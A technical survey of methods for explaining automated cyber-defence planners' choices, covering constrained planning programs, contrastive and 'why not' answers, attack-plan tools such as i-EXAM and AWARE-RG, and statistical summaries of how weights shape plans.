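Sometimes the search finds no plan that improves a given attribute. For example, if the organisation forbids leaving an intruder active, plan C is ruled out. Plan B then has the lowest downtime of the remaining plans, so the explanation gives 10 minutes as the best possible value. If a plan has the best possible value for every attribute, it involves no trade-off.

"Best possible" means best in the planner's model. If engineers forgot to include a backup server that could take over immediately, the explanation would still give 10 minutes as the minimum. An operator who knows about the backup would have good reason to question the model.

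### How the planner solves the problem with a limit

The usual method is to work backwards from the end, choosing each state's action separately. Actions can't be chosen separately when there is a limit on the whole plan's exposure, because the exposure allowed after one event depends on how much the plan risks after others. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

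The main variable, $x_{sa}$, is the expected number of times the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,C^{(i)}(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_{sa} - \sum_{s',a} \Pr(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s'a} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_0 \\ 0 & \text{for other non-goal states,} \end{cases}$$

$$\sum_a \Delta_{sa} \le 1, \qquad 0 \le x_{sa} \le X\Delta_{sa}, \qquad \Delta_{sa} \in \{0,1\},$$

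$$\sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,QA_i(s,a) \le \theta_i.$$

The equation in the second line keeps the counts consistent by requiring the system to leave each state as often as it enters it. The exceptions are the starting state, which it leaves one more time than it enters, and the goal, where it stops. A further constraint makes it reach the goal exactly once. The last line is the threshold on attribute $i$.

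In the earlier example of the compromised workstation, the count is 1 for blocking the traffic and 0.3 for restoring the database, so the expected total is 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 hours, the same as before.

The variable $\Delta_{sa}$ is a switch that is either on (1) or off (0). If it is off, the system can never take action $a$ in state $s$. If it is on, the count can be anything up to $X$, a constant large enough never to get in the way. At most one switch can be on in each state, so the result is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. (The printed program for total costs adds up the switches over states instead of actions, a slip that its companion program for average costs doesn't repeat.)

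Without the switches, the program could choose between actions at random. Suppose the attacker can be allowed to reach the database in at most one case in ten. Blocking the workstation fails too often, while taking the database offline at once is safe but loses six hours. A randomised policy could block the workstation in one case out of three and take the database offline in the other two. The attacker would then reach the database in exactly one case in ten, and the average loss would be about 5.3 hours. The switches rule out this mix, so the system has to take the database offline every time.

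Sukkerd and colleagues exclude randomised policies because, in a task with a goal, the system carries out its decision only once, and because a deterministic policy is easier to describe. Both reasons seem to apply to an attack. An operator who reads that the system could have isolated the server with a probability of one in four doesn't learn much about what would have happened to the server. If randomised policies were allowed, the explanation would also leave out plan D, because isolating the server a quarter of the time and following plan B otherwise meets the 8-thousand threshold at a cost of 35.8 points under the reduced weight, well below D's 60.8.

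The program is adapted from *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005), which notes that earlier methods could find only randomised policies for such problems. The switches make it a mixed-integer program, which can take much longer to solve than an ordinary linear one, and the system solves one for every attribute. Sukkerd and colleagues report no solving times. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that efficiently finds near-optimal deterministic policies. This algorithm might speed up the search, but a near-optimal alternative could be slightly worse than some other plan on every attribute.

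A companion program covers systems with no final goal. There, $x_{sa}$ is a long-run frequency, and another set of variables covers states that the system visits only before reaching its long-run routine.

### How the threshold decides what the operator hears

If the threshold is set just below the chosen plan's own value, which is the obvious choice, the search finds the plan with the next-best value of the attribute, and that plan can be almost identical to the chosen one. For example, a variant of plan B might block one more range of addresses, reducing the exposed records to 9,900 and increasing downtime to 11 minutes. Comparing B with this variant would be accurate, but the operator would learn almost nothing about B's main trade-offs.

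With the variant added to the four plans and the weight on exposure at 0.1, the threshold has the following effect:

| Threshold (thousand records) | Alternative found | What the operator hears about it, compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | the variant of B | 100 fewer records exposed, 1 more minute of downtime |
| 8 | D | 2,000 fewer records exposed, 35 more minutes of downtime |
| 5 | A | 8,000 fewer records exposed, 2 fewer analyst hours, 50 more minutes of downtime |
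| 1 | none | nothing |

The choice of threshold can change an operator's opinion of B. Protecting another thousand records seems to require 17.5 minutes of downtime when the alternative is D, but only about 6 minutes when it is A, which also saves the analysts time. The hospital operator, who counts a thousand exposed records as 10 points, would rightly prefer B to D and might conclude that the planner had made the right choice, even though A is better than B by the same weights.

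In this case, the operator would still learn about A from the search for plans that need less analyst work. If the planner counted only records and downtime, a threshold of 8 thousand would hide A. Every statement in the explanation would be true, but the operator would still approve a misaligned plan.

A lower threshold avoids near-copies, but if it is too low, the system finds no alternatives, as the last row of the table shows. The system must not then report plan B as "best possible", because plans A and D both expose fewer records.

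Sukkerd and colleagues solve this problem with a soft threshold, which a plan may exceed at a price. The search keeps a hard limit at the chosen plan's own value, so that the alternative cannot be worse on that attribute. It also adds a penalty that grows with the amount $v_i$ by which a plan exceeds the threshold:

$$\min_{\pi}\; J^{(i),\pi}(s_0) + \phi_i(v_i), \qquad J_i^\pi(s_0) - v_i \le \theta_i, \quad v_i \ge 0.$$

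Here $J^{(i),\pi}(s_0)$ is the plan's total cost under the changed weights and $\phi_i$ is the penalty. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 records and the penalty is 10 points for every 1,000 records above it. Plan A exceeds the threshold by 1,000 records and scores 75.2, the variant of B scores about 116, and D scores 130.8. The search therefore returns A, the alternative that shows the trade-off most clearly, although no plan meets the threshold.

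The penalty has to be steep enough to rule out the variant, which is a near-copy. At 1 point for every thousand records, the variant scores about 36 and A scores 66.2, so the planner chooses the variant again. The constraint as printed in the paper allows even B itself, because B's exposure equals the hard limit, so a programmer would have to exclude it. Sukkerd and colleagues note that a linear penalty needs tuning and suggest a curved one, such as a quadratic, which penalizes large excesses more heavily. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold and the penalty can be difficult, and leave it outside the paper's scope. Among other options, they suggest taking the threshold from the operator's own question.

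### Explaining single actions

An operator may want to know about one step rather than the whole plan. Reward decomposition, a technique from reinforcement learning, compares two actions in a single state. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and have the program learn a separate value for each:

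$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the program's estimate of the reward of type $c$ it will receive if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. To explain why it ranks one action above another, the program subtracts one action's values from the other's for each reward type and shows the differences as a bar chart.

The chart becomes hard to read when there are many types, and Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a computer game whose reward has more than ten. They therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose blocking the intruder leads to plan B's totals and isolating the server leads to plan A's. Blocking is 50 points better on downtime, 24 worse on records and 10 worse on analysts' work. The downtime advantage alone exceeds the 34 points of disadvantages, so it is a sufficient reason. The method then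 adds the smallest set of disadvantages for which every listed advantage is needed to outweigh them. Here that set is the 24 points for records, so an operator would see two bars instead of three. The same method could also shorten the Carnegie Mellon template when there are a dozen quality attributes, though it might omit a harm the operator cares about.

Reward decomposition is less suited to showing a different overall approach, because it changes only one action and then assumes the system returns to its usual policy. If that policy would reconnect an isolated server after ten minutes to limit downtime, the comparison would show a ten-minute isolation, and the operator would not see the hour-long isolation in plan A. Sukkerd and colleagues change the priorities for the whole plan, so their alternative includes the later decisions that follow from those priorities.

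One compromise is to explain only the steps where the choice of action matters most. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) call a state critical if the gap between its best and worst actions exceeds a threshold. In their example, a robot at one point on a grid can expect to travel 5.7 squares if it goes east and 9.7 if it goes south, so the explanation includes that step. It omits steps where the actions are equivalent. In their online survey, people spent less time on explanations limited to critical states but rated their own understanding lower. An operator could read a list of critical steps alongside the comparison of whole plans to see where the important decisions are.

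#### Parts that don't belong to the same plan

All the amounts in an explanation must come from the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues illustrate the problem with HRA, an earlier method that learns each reward type as if the program would pursue that reward alone. They tested it in Cliffworld, a small grid containing gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs. Directly below the treasure, the program kept walking into a wall, so it collected neither the treasure nor the gold. The separate values revealed that HRA's estimates assumed the program could collect both, even though stepping onto the treasure would end the game.

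A security planner would make the same mistake if it reported the lowest possible value of each harm. In the table of plans, these are 2,000 records, no downtime and one analyst hour, but no single plan achieves all three. To avoid this, Juozapaitis and colleagues update every reward type according to the action that is best overall. They prove that the separate values are then correct in the long run, provided the program can store a value for every state and action. A planner with an explicit model, such as that of Sukkerd and colleagues, needs no such proof because it can calculate each attribute directly for the chosen policy.

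The separate values can also reveal a badly designed reward. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the program's decisions depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to help it learn, such as those for low speed and for being near the landing pad. The reward for landing safely had hardly any influence. Designers of automated defenders add similar rewards, so an engineer could use the technique to check which rewards most influence a defender's decisions. The case studies were meant for specialists in reinforcement learning, and none involved security.

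### From a building to a network

In his January 2020 report, Garlan says the project aims to explain the mitigation plans of self-protecting systems, but the report's experiment is about robot navigation. In a later talk, he suggests two more uses, scheduling clinic appointments and sending drones on reconnaissance, but gives no results for either. Nobody in this line of work has shown that the explanations are practical for a real network.

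The robot's plan was easier to explain in one respect, because it was a route on a map. Sukkerd and colleagues showed both the chosen plan and the alternatives as drawings, and they regard the general problem of summarising a policy as outside their scope. "Isolate the server now" is short enough to fit the template, but a response that depends on which of fifty machines the intruder reaches next is hard to summarise in a sentence or draw on a map. Without a good summary, the operator learns the consequences of an alternative but not which actions it involves.

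The building also stayed the same whichever route the robot took, whereas an intruder may react to a response, for example by deleting files on noticing that a server has gone offline. A model can include this reaction as a probability, but there may be little evidence of how intruders react to an action that the organisation rarely takes. After the attack, the operator can compare the predictions for plan B with what happened, but the predictions for plan A are harder to check because nobody carried it out.

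## Answering an operator who asks "why not?"

An operator may already have a different plan in mind. For example, after reading the explanation for plan B, the operator may ask, "Why not copy the server's disk before patching it?" Patching may destroy traces that investigators need. The planner doesn't count that loss, so nothing would lead the system to suggest copying the disk when it picks the alternatives itself.

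To answer, the system turns the question into a constraint. It runs the planner again with the same weights, accepts only plans that do what the operator suggested, and compares the cheapest of them with the original:

$$\pi_\varphi = \arg\min_{\pi \,\models\, \varphi} J^{\pi}(s_0), \qquad \Delta = J^{\pi_\varphi}(s_0) - J^{\pi^*}(s_0).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the operator's request, $\pi \models \varphi$ means that plan $\pi$ meets it, $\pi^*$ is the original plan and $\Delta$ is the number of points the request adds. In the invented case, suppose the plan that meets the request with the fewest points blocks the intruder's traffic, copies the disk and then patches the server. It exposes 15,000 records because the server stays vulnerable for longer, causes 10 minutes of downtime and takes 5 analyst hours. It scores 80 points, against 55 for plan B. The operator reads that copying the disk first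 would expose another 5,000 records and take two more hours of work. The 25-point difference doesn't include the value of the traces, so the operator has to judge whether they are worth the extra points. If they are, plan B was misaligned, and the operator has found an attribute missing from the value system.

The operator's alternative can't be better than the planner's plan if the planner found the best one, but many planners can't guarantee that. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) point out in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* that planners can't be expected to find optimal plans for problems with time and continuous quantities, and that a user's suggestion may improve the plan. When it does, the system should adopt the suggestion instead of defending its own choice.

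The Carnegie Mellon group worked on such questions within its security project. In July 2019, Garlan reported a tool that let users ask "why" and "why not" about specific behaviour and gave contrastive answers. He also said the group had piloted a study with human participants. An abstract on the research portal CPS-VO describes the approach as work in progress.

### Getting the planner to answer the question that was meant

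Borgo and colleagues built XAI-PLAN, a framework for planners in general, and demonstrated it on deliveries. The user selects an action in the plan, sees which other actions were possible at that point and picks one. The planner then produces a plan that includes it.

A planner can easily follow such an instruction and miss its purpose. If asked to isolate a server, it may do so and reconnect the server a moment later, because that is the quickest way back to its original plan. XAI-PLAN can prevent the planner from undoing the user's action, but other failures are harder to prevent. In the delivery example, two trucks carry two packages to different places. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, and so asks for the first package to go into the truck that already holds the second. When the planner replans from the beginning with that loading action as an extra goal, it swaps the packages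 between the trucks and still uses both.

Planning onwards from the moment after the user's action gives a plan with one truck, but keeps all the earlier steps. In a variant where one driver starts far away, that driver still walks to the depot, although nobody needs him any longer, and the deliveries end at 186 time units. An operator who saw only this plan would reject the suggestion because of a delay it doesn't require. Borgo and colleagues reduce the time to 104 units by planning the part after the user's action first and then replanning the part before it. They concede that even this method can lose the context of a suggestion, and they do not settle how to identify which parts of the context matter.

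### Questions about order and time

"Copy the disk before patching" concerns the order of two actions, which a limit on a total cannot express. Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over the course of a run. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including $\mathsf{G}$ for "always", $\mathsf{F}$ for "at some point" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until". The operator's request becomes

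$$(\neg\,\text{patch} \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, \text{copy}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,\text{patch},$$

which means that the system doesn't patch until it has copied the disk, and that it does patch at some point. The last part matters. Without it, the planner could isolate the server, copy the disk and never patch. If that cost 76 points, it would beat the 80-point plan, and the operator would get an answer about isolation.

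To enforce the formula, the system adds a record of progress to the planner's state, in this case whether it has copied the disk and whether it has patched the server. It forbids patching before copying and doesn't accept a run as complete until both have happened. Longer formulas need more memory, and every addition multiplies the number of states the planner has to consider.

When outcomes are uncertain, someone also has to decide how strictly to interpret the operator's request. If copying a disk fails one time in twenty, no plan can guarantee a copy, but a plan can produce one with 95 per cent probability.

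The notation can also describe a difference between plans. *AWARE-RG* (Bashir, Podder and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Kim and colleagues that infers a temporal statement distinguishing two sets of plans. An operator comparing two long responses might learn that one always copies a disk before doing anything else to the machine.

Plain temporal logic can express the order of events but not their clock times. To answer a question such as "Why not isolate the payroll server between six and seven, after the payments have gone out?", the system needs a time window. Borgo and colleagues give the chosen action an extra condition that becomes true at the start of the window and false at the end, so the planner can begin the action only during the window.

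### Follow-up questions, and requests that no plan can meet

XAI-PLAN keeps every plan it has produced, and the user can pick any of them and change it again. In the invented case, the operator might accept that copying the disk adds 25 points but object to the 15 thousand exposed records and set a limit of 10 thousand. Suppose the best remaining plan isolates the server, copies the disk and patches, for a total of 91 points. The increase over the original plan is now 36 points, up from 25. If the planner is optimal and the operator only adds constraints, this increase can never shrink, so the operator can see how many points each new demand adds.

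If the operator now also asks for no more than 30 minutes of downtime, no plan is left. "Impossible" would be a correct answer but a useless one. The system can do better by dropping each request in turn and planning again:

| Request dropped | Records exposed (thousands) | Downtime (minutes) | Analyst hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the disk before patching | 10 | 10 | 3 | 55 |
| At most 10 thousand records | 15 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
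| At most 30 minutes of downtime | 2 | 60 | 5 | 91 |

Dropping any one request makes a plan possible again, so all three contribute to the conflict. With a dozen constraints, most would probably be irrelevant, and the system would have to search for a smallest conflicting set. The system should also mark limits that the operator has no authority to relax, such as those set by law.

A planner that stops at a time limit hasn't shown that the request is impossible. The operator needs to know whether the planner proved that no such plan exists or only failed to find one in, say, thirty seconds, because in the second case the operator can still insist on the request.

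### Exploring a game with xGames

Game theory treats the attacker as a player with its own aims who sees the defender's move and then chooses a reply, whereas a Markov decision process assigns probabilities to the attacker's reactions. The Carnegie Mellon group also plans defences using game theory. According to SoS-VO, one of the group's models treats each component of the defended system as a separate player, so that uncompromised components can cooperate when an attacker has taken over others.

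The result is a tree of moves and replies that an operator can hardly read. In January 2021, Garlan reported xGames, a tool for exploring this tree. Engineers define the game in Gambit, software for building games and computing their equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. xGames shows the tree on a web page, where the operator can select a point to see the state of play and ask "why", "why not" and "what if" about other courses of action. A linked display of the system's architecture shows which components the attacker has compromised and which the defender has protected at that point.

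Garlan's report doesn't explain how xGames computes its answers, but a small invented game shows what an answer must contain. If the defender isolates a server, the attacker can wipe it, for a loss of 40 points, or leave, for a loss of 10. If the defender blocks the traffic, the attacker can switch to another address, for a loss of 25, or leave, for a loss of 5. Against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, blocking is better because it loses 25 points and isolation loses 40. The answer to "Why not isolate it?" is that the attacker would then wipe the server. An operator who knows of a safe backup might ask, "What if wiping did no harm?" Isolation would then lose at most 10 points, compared with 25 for blocking, and would be the better move.

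Such an answer is only as reliable as its assumption about what the attacker wants. For example, a thief who hopes to come back may not wipe anything. The January 2021 report doesn't evaluate xGames, so it doesn't show whether operators understood the answers or chose better responses.

### Defending a choice and correcting a hypothesis

An operator who asks "Why not isolate the server?" is proposing something that would work. The answer compares the drawbacks of the options, and the operator may reasonably disagree with it because the dispute may be about values. An analyst who asks "Why couldn't an attacker get from the mail server to the database?" is hypothesizing that the network allows this attack. How the drawbacks are weighted is irrelevant to that question. The attack either works or doesn't, so if the analyst's hypothesis conflicts with the model, one of them is factually wrong.

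Two systems from Colorado State University, i-EXAM and AWARE-RG, deal with attacks in this second way. In both, the planner produces plans that an attacker could follow. The actions in these plans include exploits, each with conditions that must hold before it works. The attacker's goal is to take over a chosen machine in i-EXAM and to cause physical harm in an industrial plant in AWARE-RG. AWARE-RG's actions therefore also include faults that spread through the machinery.

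#### i-EXAM

*i-EXAM* (Podder, Ganim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, demonstrated at the planning conference ICAPS, that helps an administrator harden a network before an attack. The administrator selects a machine to protect and chooses either to remove every route to it or to lengthen the shortest one. i-EXAM builds its model from network and vulnerability scans, displays an attack on a map of the network, and offers several sets of changes.

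The calculations come from an earlier framework, which Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, tried on a test network of six servers. They found 21 sets of attack paths to the administration server. SPEAR then searched for changes that would block every attack while leaving a connection for legitimate use, and returned four options of two changes each. One was to upgrade a monitoring program, Ganglia, and modify a driver on the same server. No option contains another, because the framework doesn't know what each change would cost the organisation and leaves that judgement to the administrator. For the other aim, SPEAR found that upgrading the Apache web server would lengthen the shortest attack from three steps to five. (This measure counts steps, so five easy exploits rate as harder than three difficult ones.)

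i-EXAM justifies an option by finding how its changes invalidate several attack plans that worked on the old network. A language model then puts the result into words. For example, an administrator who chose the Ganglia upgrade might read that an attack now fails because it needed the old version.

These failed attacks illustrate the benefit, but they are a sample and can't establish that no attack remains. Establishing that requires the planner to find no plan at all. In the SPEAR paper, Podder and colleagues prove that plans in their model correspond exactly to paths in their graph of the network, so the planner cannot miss a path in the graph, although it will miss any vulnerability that the scanner missed.

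The evaluation measured computing time. On generated networks of 30 machines, finding two ways to block all attacks took 54 minutes on average. A shortcut that favours changes blocking the most known attacks cut the average to 28 minutes. On the small test network, the shortcut was slower for most targets. The worst case, lengthening attacks on the file server, took almost nine hours with the shortcut and under six without it. The tests ran on a modest dual-core machine, but even so the method suits preparation better than a response to an intruder already inside. Podder and colleagues list usability studies with experts as future work, so there is no evidence yet that the explanations help administrators choose.

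#### AWARE-RG

In AWARE-RG, the analyst proposes the attack. The setting is an industrial plant, where some staff look after the computer network and others look after the machinery. Bashir and colleagues modelled the flare system, which burns off gas, at a gas plant in Algeria. The event to prevent is a flameout, when the flame goes out.

The analyst types the steps of an attack and asks why it would, or would not, cause a flameout. A language model matches each step to an action in the planning model, and an expert checks the match. For a "why" question, the planner inserts any steps the analyst left out. One network analyst proposed exploiting a Windows server and then a programmable controller (the small computer that operates the valves) to put out the flame. AWARE-RG found that the attacker would also need access to a particular port on the controller, and that the controller would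 have to be compromised. It recommended restricting the port, and detecting and isolating a compromised controller.

For a "why not" question, AWARE-RG looks for the level of detail at which the attack fails. It keeps simplified versions of the model, each with some facts removed. Removing a fact also removes any condition that depends on it, so every attack that works in the full model $M$ works in a simplified version $f_P(M)$ too:

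$$\pi \text{ valid in } M \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ valid in } f_P(M).$$

An attack that fails in a simplified version of the model therefore also fails in the full model. AWARE-RG starts with the simplest version the analyst may see and adds detail until the attack fails. This happens roughly where the analyst's picture of the plant differs from the model, and the condition that failed is the explanation. One machinery analyst assumed that an attacker could exploit the controller and then use it to close a chain of valves. The attack worked in the simplest version but failed in the next, because after the exploit the controller was no longer in the working state that the later steps needed.

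Bashir and colleagues call such failed conditions "hardening pointers", meaning things to monitor or strengthen. This makes sense for a closed port, but less sense for a controller that the attack has knocked out. The controller's failure blocks this route to a flameout, but it is hardly a defence to preserve.

A more serious problem with "why not" questions is that a correct answer can mislead. The published results use the same three steps (Windows server, controller, flameout) for both a "why" and a "why not" question. When asked why the attack works, AWARE-RG adds the missing port access and confirms the danger. When asked why it doesn't work, AWARE-RG reports that port access is missing and recommends restricting the port. Both answers are true of the steps as written, but an analyst who reads only the second may conclude that the plant is safe. Under Bashir and colleagues' definition,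 an attack is blocked only if no added steps can make it work, yet their procedure for "why not" questions doesn't try adding any. Running the repair step first would let the system report that the attack fails as written but succeeds with the added steps.

Bashir and colleagues tested AWARE-RG on 100 queries for which three experts had worked out the correct answers. It chose the right level of detail in 96 per cent of cases. When it filled gaps in an attack, 93 per cent of the conditions it reported as missing were correct, and it found 90 per cent of those the experts had identified. Results were weakest when machinery analysts named the wrong vulnerability. In those cases it chose the right level 83 per cent of the time, and its rate of unsupported claims was 8 per cent. The listed queries took between 75 and 182 seconds each. All of these results come from one plant model, and the team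 has yet to study how practitioners use the answers.

### What an answer may give away

AWARE-RG also limits what each person learns. Under the need-to-know principle, a plant may want to keep valve states from its network staff and network weaknesses from its machinery staff, so that neither group can plan a complete attack. The network analyst in the example learned that the attack would impair process control, but not how it would affect each valve.

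Bashir and colleagues group the model's 90 facts by attack stage, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They reveal or hide each group as a whole, and represent the other department's groups by broad labels such as "has initial access". An explanation then exposes about 6 facts on average instead of all 90. Without these labels, 34 of the 100 queries had no explanation that the analyst was allowed to see.

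In 300 outputs, an automatic check found no forbidden fact. But the check searched for the facts' formal names, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary sentence can convey the same information without them. Their results contain a likely example. A network analyst guessed a sequence of valve failures, and the system confirmed that one valve had to be blocked before another would close. It introduced no new names because the analyst had already mentioned both valves.

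A malicious analyst can learn more by asking repeatedly, either submitting incomplete attacks and collecting the missing steps or putting the same question from two roles and comparing the answers. Bashir and colleagues tried ten hostile queries, including both tricks, and found no forbidden names in the replies. Their guarantee doesn't cover analysts who pool what they have learned. They plan to have the system keep a history of its explanations, which could help it detect when harmless answers add up to a harmful one.

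An intruder with a stolen operator account would gain more from a system that answers questions than from a fixed report. The intruder could use "what if" questions in xGames to rehearse an attack against the defender's predicted replies. i-EXAM displays routes to a chosen server that keep working until somebody blocks them. Organisations therefore have reason to guard such tools as closely as the systems they protect, and to log both questions and answers.

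Hiding information also weakens the answer for honest users. AWARE-RG's published procedure for "why not" questions tests an attack only in the versions of the model that the analyst is allowed to see. If the only obstacle to the attack is in other versions, the analyst won't learn of it and may spend money defending against an attack that cannot happen.

The same problem would arise with mitigation plans. Suppose the planner rules out isolating a server because investigators are secretly watching an employee who uses it. If the system cites only downtime as the reason, the operator may decide the downtime is acceptable, isolate the server and ruin the investigation. If the system instead cites a restriction outside the operator's role, the operator will know to consult someone first, but this also reveals that there is a secret. Bashir and colleagues chose to conceal even whether AWARE-RG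 has withheld anything. This makes it harder for a malicious analyst to probe for secrets, but it also means an honest analyst can't tell whether an answer is complete.

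## Showing how priorities determine the plan

Contrastive explanations and answers to "why not?" each concern a single decision. An operator who supervises the system for months also needs to know how it decides in general, and which plans it would choose if its weights were different. This is the last of Garlan's six questions. When there are only a few plans, the system can compute the answer exactly.

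### Switching points

Suppose a thousand exposed records weigh $w$ points and the other weights stay as they are. Plan A then scores $2w + 65$ and plan B scores $10w + 25$. The two are equal at $w = 5$, so B gives way to A when a thousand records weigh more than 5. In general, plans $P$ and $Q$ tie when the weight on attribute $i$ is

$$k_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} k_j\,(P_j - Q_j)}{Q_i - P_i},$$

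where $P_j$ is plan $P$'s total for attribute $j$. Repeating the calculation for each weight gives the range over which the planner chooses B:

| Weight on | Current value | Planner chooses B | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand records | 3 | below 5 | A |
| A minute of downtime | 1 | between 0.68 and 7.5 | A below, C above |
| An analyst hour | 5 | below 13 | A |

The plan is most sensitive to the weight on downtime. Cutting that weight by a third would change the plan, whereas the weight on records would have to rise by two-thirds, so a team with time to check only one weight should check downtime. The table also shows that lowering the weight on records never makes the planner choose plan C, which keeps the intruder under observation. Even with that weight at zero, B would still win by 25 points to 30.

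Each row assumes that the other weights stay fixed. If a thousand records weigh 4 and an analyst hour weighs 10, both values are inside their ranges, but A scores 78 and B scores 80. With downtime at 1 point a minute, A beats B exactly when four times the weight on records plus the weight on analyst hours exceeds 25. An operator can use that rule, but with six attributes and dozens of plans there would be too many rules to read.

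### From hundreds of plans to a few families

Because a planner for a real network doesn't start with a list of plans to compare, Wohlrab and colleagues run it hundreds of times with different weights and analyse the results statistically. Each run becomes a table row that records the weights, the plan's expected totals and its action wherever there is a choice.

Their smallest example shows why people learn so little from the weights alone. A robot has two routes to its goal. The first is shorter and has fewer obstacles, while the second avoids private areas. With equal weights, the planner chooses the second route, although it is worse on two of the three attributes, because the planner scores each attribute from 0 to 1, with 0 for the worst value. The second route scores 1 for privacy and 0 for both time and collisions. The first scores 0 for privacy, 0.5 for collisions and only 0.147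 for time, because it is only slightly shorter.

The main demonstration uses a map with 69 locations and 194 connections. The planner produced 215 plans for it, and the researchers applied four techniques to the table.

*Principal component analysis* finds the directions in which the rows differ most and shows how strongly each numerical column contributes to them. On the resulting plot, columns that rise together point the same way, while those pointing in opposite directions are attributes the planner trades against each other. On this map, a high weight on privacy went with longer journeys and more collisions, and the robot often avoided collisions by driving through private areas.

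Wohlrab and colleagues also observe that the three weights are negatively correlated in the plot, and conclude that people have to decide which attribute to prioritise. But the correlation arises because the weights always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others on any map, regardless of how the robot behaves.

*Multiple correspondence analysis* is a similar method for columns that contain names instead of numbers, such as "from location 11, go to location 12". It shows which actions tend to occur in the same plans. For example, plans that included the move from location 11 to location 12 usually continued along the same two stretches.

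*Clustering* sorts the plans into families. The algorithm used here, k-means, assigns each plan to the family with the closest average. It produced four families, which the researchers named fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. An operator could learn four descriptions far more easily than 215 plans, though the names are the researchers' interpretation and the algorithm doesn't check them.

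*Decision trees* then predict a single decision from the weights. The researchers looked for actions that were unusually common in one family of plans and rare in the others, and chose the robot's move from location 11. Plans that avoid intrusion leave it for a public area, plans that avoid collisions leave it for a private one, and most fast or balanced plans never go there. The tree splits first on the weight given to privacy, and a reader can follow its branches to see where the robot's behaviour changes.

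The tree's thresholds are switching points estimated from samples. A tree normally tests one weight at a time, but the true boundary between two plans usually depends on several weights together, like the condition for A to beat B. The tree approximates this boundary with steps, so it is least reliable close to a switch, where an operator would most want to check the weights.

### Drones and the number of families

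The second demonstration used DARTSim, a simulator in which a fleet of drones looks for targets amid threats that can shoot it down. Flying in tight formation or switching on electronic countermeasures makes the fleet safer but also makes it more likely to miss a target. The planner had to balance safety against finding targets, and Wohlrab and colleagues ran it under 200 weightings of the two.

One decision in the second of five flight segments separated the families. If the weight on avoiding destruction was below 0.82, the fleet descended by two levels, which helps it to find targets. From 0.82 to 0.91 it stayed at the same height, and above 0.91 it climbed. An operator could see from this explanation that raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 will not affect that decision, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 will make the fleet climb instead of descend.

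The two weights add up to 1, though, so only one number could vary. Sorting the 200 runs by that number would have shown the same thresholds without any machine learning. The robot example is a better test because it has two numbers to vary, but it is still much simpler than a security planner with a dozen attributes.

The three families contained 81.5, 9.5 and 9 per cent of the plans. These shares closely match the widths of the three ranges of weights, 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, so they reflect how the researchers spread the weights. It doesn't follow that four plans in five are risky, or that the risky plan is the normal choice, though an operator might read the shares that way.

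The number of families also depended on how the researchers recorded the actions. Clustering the table gave three families when it listed actions by name and five when it converted them to changes in altitude. Wohlrab and colleagues kept the three because named actions describe the plans more directly. This is a reasonable choice, but if a system tells an operator "there are three kinds of response", that number partly reflects how the actions were recorded.

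To check the families, the researchers sorted the plans by hand and compared the results with the algorithm's. The average recall, the share of a family's hand-sorted plans that the algorithm put in the same family, was 0.850 for the robot and 0.833 for the drones. These averages count every family equally, so with three families, 0.833 could mean that the algorithm placed every plan correctly for two families and misplaced half of the third.

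### How much information remains

Wohlrab and colleagues measured how many variables a reader could ignore, and how much of the variation among plans the first two axes of each plot captured:

| System and type of data | Variables | Relevant variables | Reduction | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, numerical | 22 | 20 | 9% | 75% |
| Drones, numerical | 16 | 15 | 6% | 65% |
| Robot, mainly named actions | 35 | 25 | 29% | 78% |
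| Drones, mainly named actions | 80 | 35 | 56% | 56% |

For numerical data, the plot hardly shortens the list of variables. The reduction is largest for the drones' actions, but so is the loss, because the two axes leave out 44 per cent of the variation. The last column also describes a plot made from all the variables, so it doesn't measure how much someone would understand from the 35 relevant ones alone.

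Generating the robot's plans took 43 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and drawing the plots took another 20. The method is meant to teach people about the tradeoffs and help them set the weights, not to run continuously while a system operates, so in security it would be used during preparation.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of attributes. Steps of 0.05 give 231 possible weightings for three attributes and 53,130 for six. At the robot planner's speed, the larger set would take nearly three hours, and a planner for a large network would probably be slower. Wohlrab and colleagues suggest sampling coarsely first, then more finely around the thresholds.

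They didn't test whether anyone understands the results, and they acknowledge that untrained users may find the plots difficult. Some evidence comes from a related tool for software design. In *Supporting the Exploration of Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Large Design Spaces*, Diaz-Pace, Wohlrab and Garlan report a think-aloud study in which nine participants from universities and industry explored tradeoffs through clusters and visualisations. They conclude that the techniques can be useful, but a study of nine people doing a design task can't show whether an operator would set better weights for a security system.

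### Whether the method has reached security

To judge how widely the method might apply, Wohlrab and colleagues reviewed 24 example systems that researchers of self-adjusting software share. They listed the data someone would need to extract from each, but didn't run the method on the collection. The review suggests that many such systems have several competing attributes and plans that fit into a table.

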